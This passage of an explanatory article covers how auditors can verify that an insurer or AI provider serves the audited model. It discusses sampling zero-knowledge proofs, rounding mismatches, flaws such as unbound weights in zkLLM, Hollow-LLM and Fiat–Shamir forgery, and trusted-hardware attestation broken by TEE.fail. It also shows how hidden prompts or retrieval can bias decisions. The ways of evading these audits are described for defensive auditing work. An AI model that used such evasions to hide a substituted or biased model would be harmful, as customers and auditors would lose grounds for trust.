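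However, checking a fixed share of answers is a poor rule. If a different model wrote 1 per cent of the answers, 460 random checks would catch at least one of them 99 per cent of the time. The chatbot's provider could make that many proofs a day with five graphics processors. An insurer that decides 5,000 claims a year and proves one in a thousand would make only five proofs, which would miss the same rate of substitution 95 per cent of the time. It should prove a much larger share, and it handles few enough claims to do so.

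Sampling works only if the provider is bound to its answers before it learns which ones the auditor will check. In OATH, the customers' hashes bind the provider to its answers.

A faster option is to check only part of the computation behind each answer. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to every intermediate value in a run of the model. The auditor starts at a random output and traces a random path back to the input, checking that each value along it follows from the previous layer. This takes the provider milliseconds instead of minutes. In experiments with an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the test detected substitute models that behaved very differently, and several natural attempts to forge the intermediate values failed. But the method reveals some information about the model, and its formal guarantee covers only substitutes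 whose behaviour differs substantially, which might exclude a biased model that agrees with the audited one on most claims.

### Rounding and the model that customers get

The proof covers a rounded version of the model, but the insurer may be using the original to decide customers' claims. If the two versions disagree on one claim in 200, a sample of 7,600 decisions will contain about 38 mismatches, and an honest insurer will appear to be cheating.

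The auditor could tolerate some mismatches, but a dishonest insurer could use them to shift the parity gap. If the auditor accepts mismatches on 1 per cent of the decisions in each group, the insurer can shift the gap by up to 0.02.

The better solution is to give customers the rounded model's answers, and to audit that version too. This seems practical for an insurer with a small model. For language models, Xia and colleagues report that 12-bit whole numbers closely preserved small models' output. They leave open how to make different machines produce identical results. Floating-point sums can depend on the order of addition, and a tiny difference can change one token and then everything the model writes after it.

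### Errors in the proof system

Xia and colleagues found a serious flaw in the version of zkLLM's code they tested. The software correctly rejected truncated inputs and corrupted intermediate values, but it did not tie the values of the weights to the statement being proved, so a proof still passed after the researchers changed the weights. An insurer using this code could have certified one model and served another. Before relying on a proof system, an auditor should try to prove false statements with it, including statements about altered weights.

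Correct software can also prove less than customers expect. Xia and colleagues cite an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a provider chooses the weights of a large model so that most of its computation does nothing. The provider can then run a much smaller model and still prove that the answers came from the large one. A customer who pays for a large model therefore cannot rely on the proof to show that they got one. A fairness audit of the hollow model remains valid, since customers get the answers of the model that passed.

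Proofs that customers check on their own usually replace the auditor's random numbers with the output of a hash function (the Fiat–Shamir transform). Khovratovich and colleagues attacked this step. For any program, they could write an equivalent set of constraints that let them "prove" whatever output they wanted. The attack requires constraints that can compute the hash function, so one repair is to choose a hash function too complex for the constraints to compute. OATH builds on interactive proofs, in which the auditor can supply the random numbers directly.

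### Trusted hardware

A provider can also use a chip that reports what software it is running. This is called attestation, and it usually works like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software that it loads. Together, these hashes form a measurement of the system.
3. The auditor sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the measurement.
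4. The auditor checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one recorded at the audit.

The chip also encrypts its memory to keep the machine's owner from reading or changing it. If the measured software loads only weights with the certified fingerprint, a valid signature links the service to the audited model.

Attestation is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, typically slowing a language model by a few per cent. It also covers the floating-point model that customers use. Companies have begun to adopt it, mainly to protect data. Google described such a system for its AI services in November 2025, and Anthropic published a preliminary design in June 2025, according to noze.

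In return, the auditor has to trust the manufacturer, the design of the chip, all the measured software and whoever has physical access to the machine. NVIDIA's description of the protections in its H100 chip explicitly excludes sophisticated physical attacks. In October 2025, security researchers published TEE.fail, a physical attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted signing keys from Intel machines with up-to-date software and showed how stolen keys could make unprotected AI workloads appear to be running on protected NVIDIA hardware.

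This is a serious weakness in an audit, because the suspected cheat may own the machine. Attestation is more convincing if a cloud company with no interest in helping the insurer runs the hardware. The insurer could also use attestation for every decision and prove a random sample in zero knowledge. To cheat undetected, it would then have to break the hardware's security, and the sample would have to miss every decision it cheated on.

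### Prompts, tools and rules around the model

Even if the insurer uses the audited weights, the software around them can change the decisions. Suppose a language model handles claims, and the insurer adds a hidden instruction to be strict with customers from one part of town. A proof of inference that treats the instruction as a private input will still be valid. To prevent this, the insurer has to commit to the instructions as well as the weights, and the auditor has to test them together.

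Retrieval, in which the software searches a collection of documents and adds the results to the prompt, raises a similar problem. The insurer can commit to the collection and prove that each passage came from it, but could still pick passages that support denying the claim, so the proof also has to cover the search. If the model calls an outside tool, such as a database of repair prices, someone has to vouch for what the tool returned.

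Researchers have started to build proofs for such systems. Xia and colleagues list zkAgent, which covers the transcript of a language-model agent in a single proof and takes about 0.3 seconds per generated token. That figure is for GPT-2, a 2019 model far smaller than those behind today's agents. Trusted hardware can cover fixed instructions and search software more easily, by including them in the measurement, but it can't guarantee that an outside tool's answers are true.

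Simple models have surrounding software too. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention the steps that prepare a model's inputs and the business rules that companies add. An insurer's software might fill in a missing repair cost with a very high number, or send every claim from certain postcodes to a clerk who rejects most of them. A proof that the model approved a claim doesn't show that the insurer paid it, so the auditor would have to compare the signed decisions with payment records.
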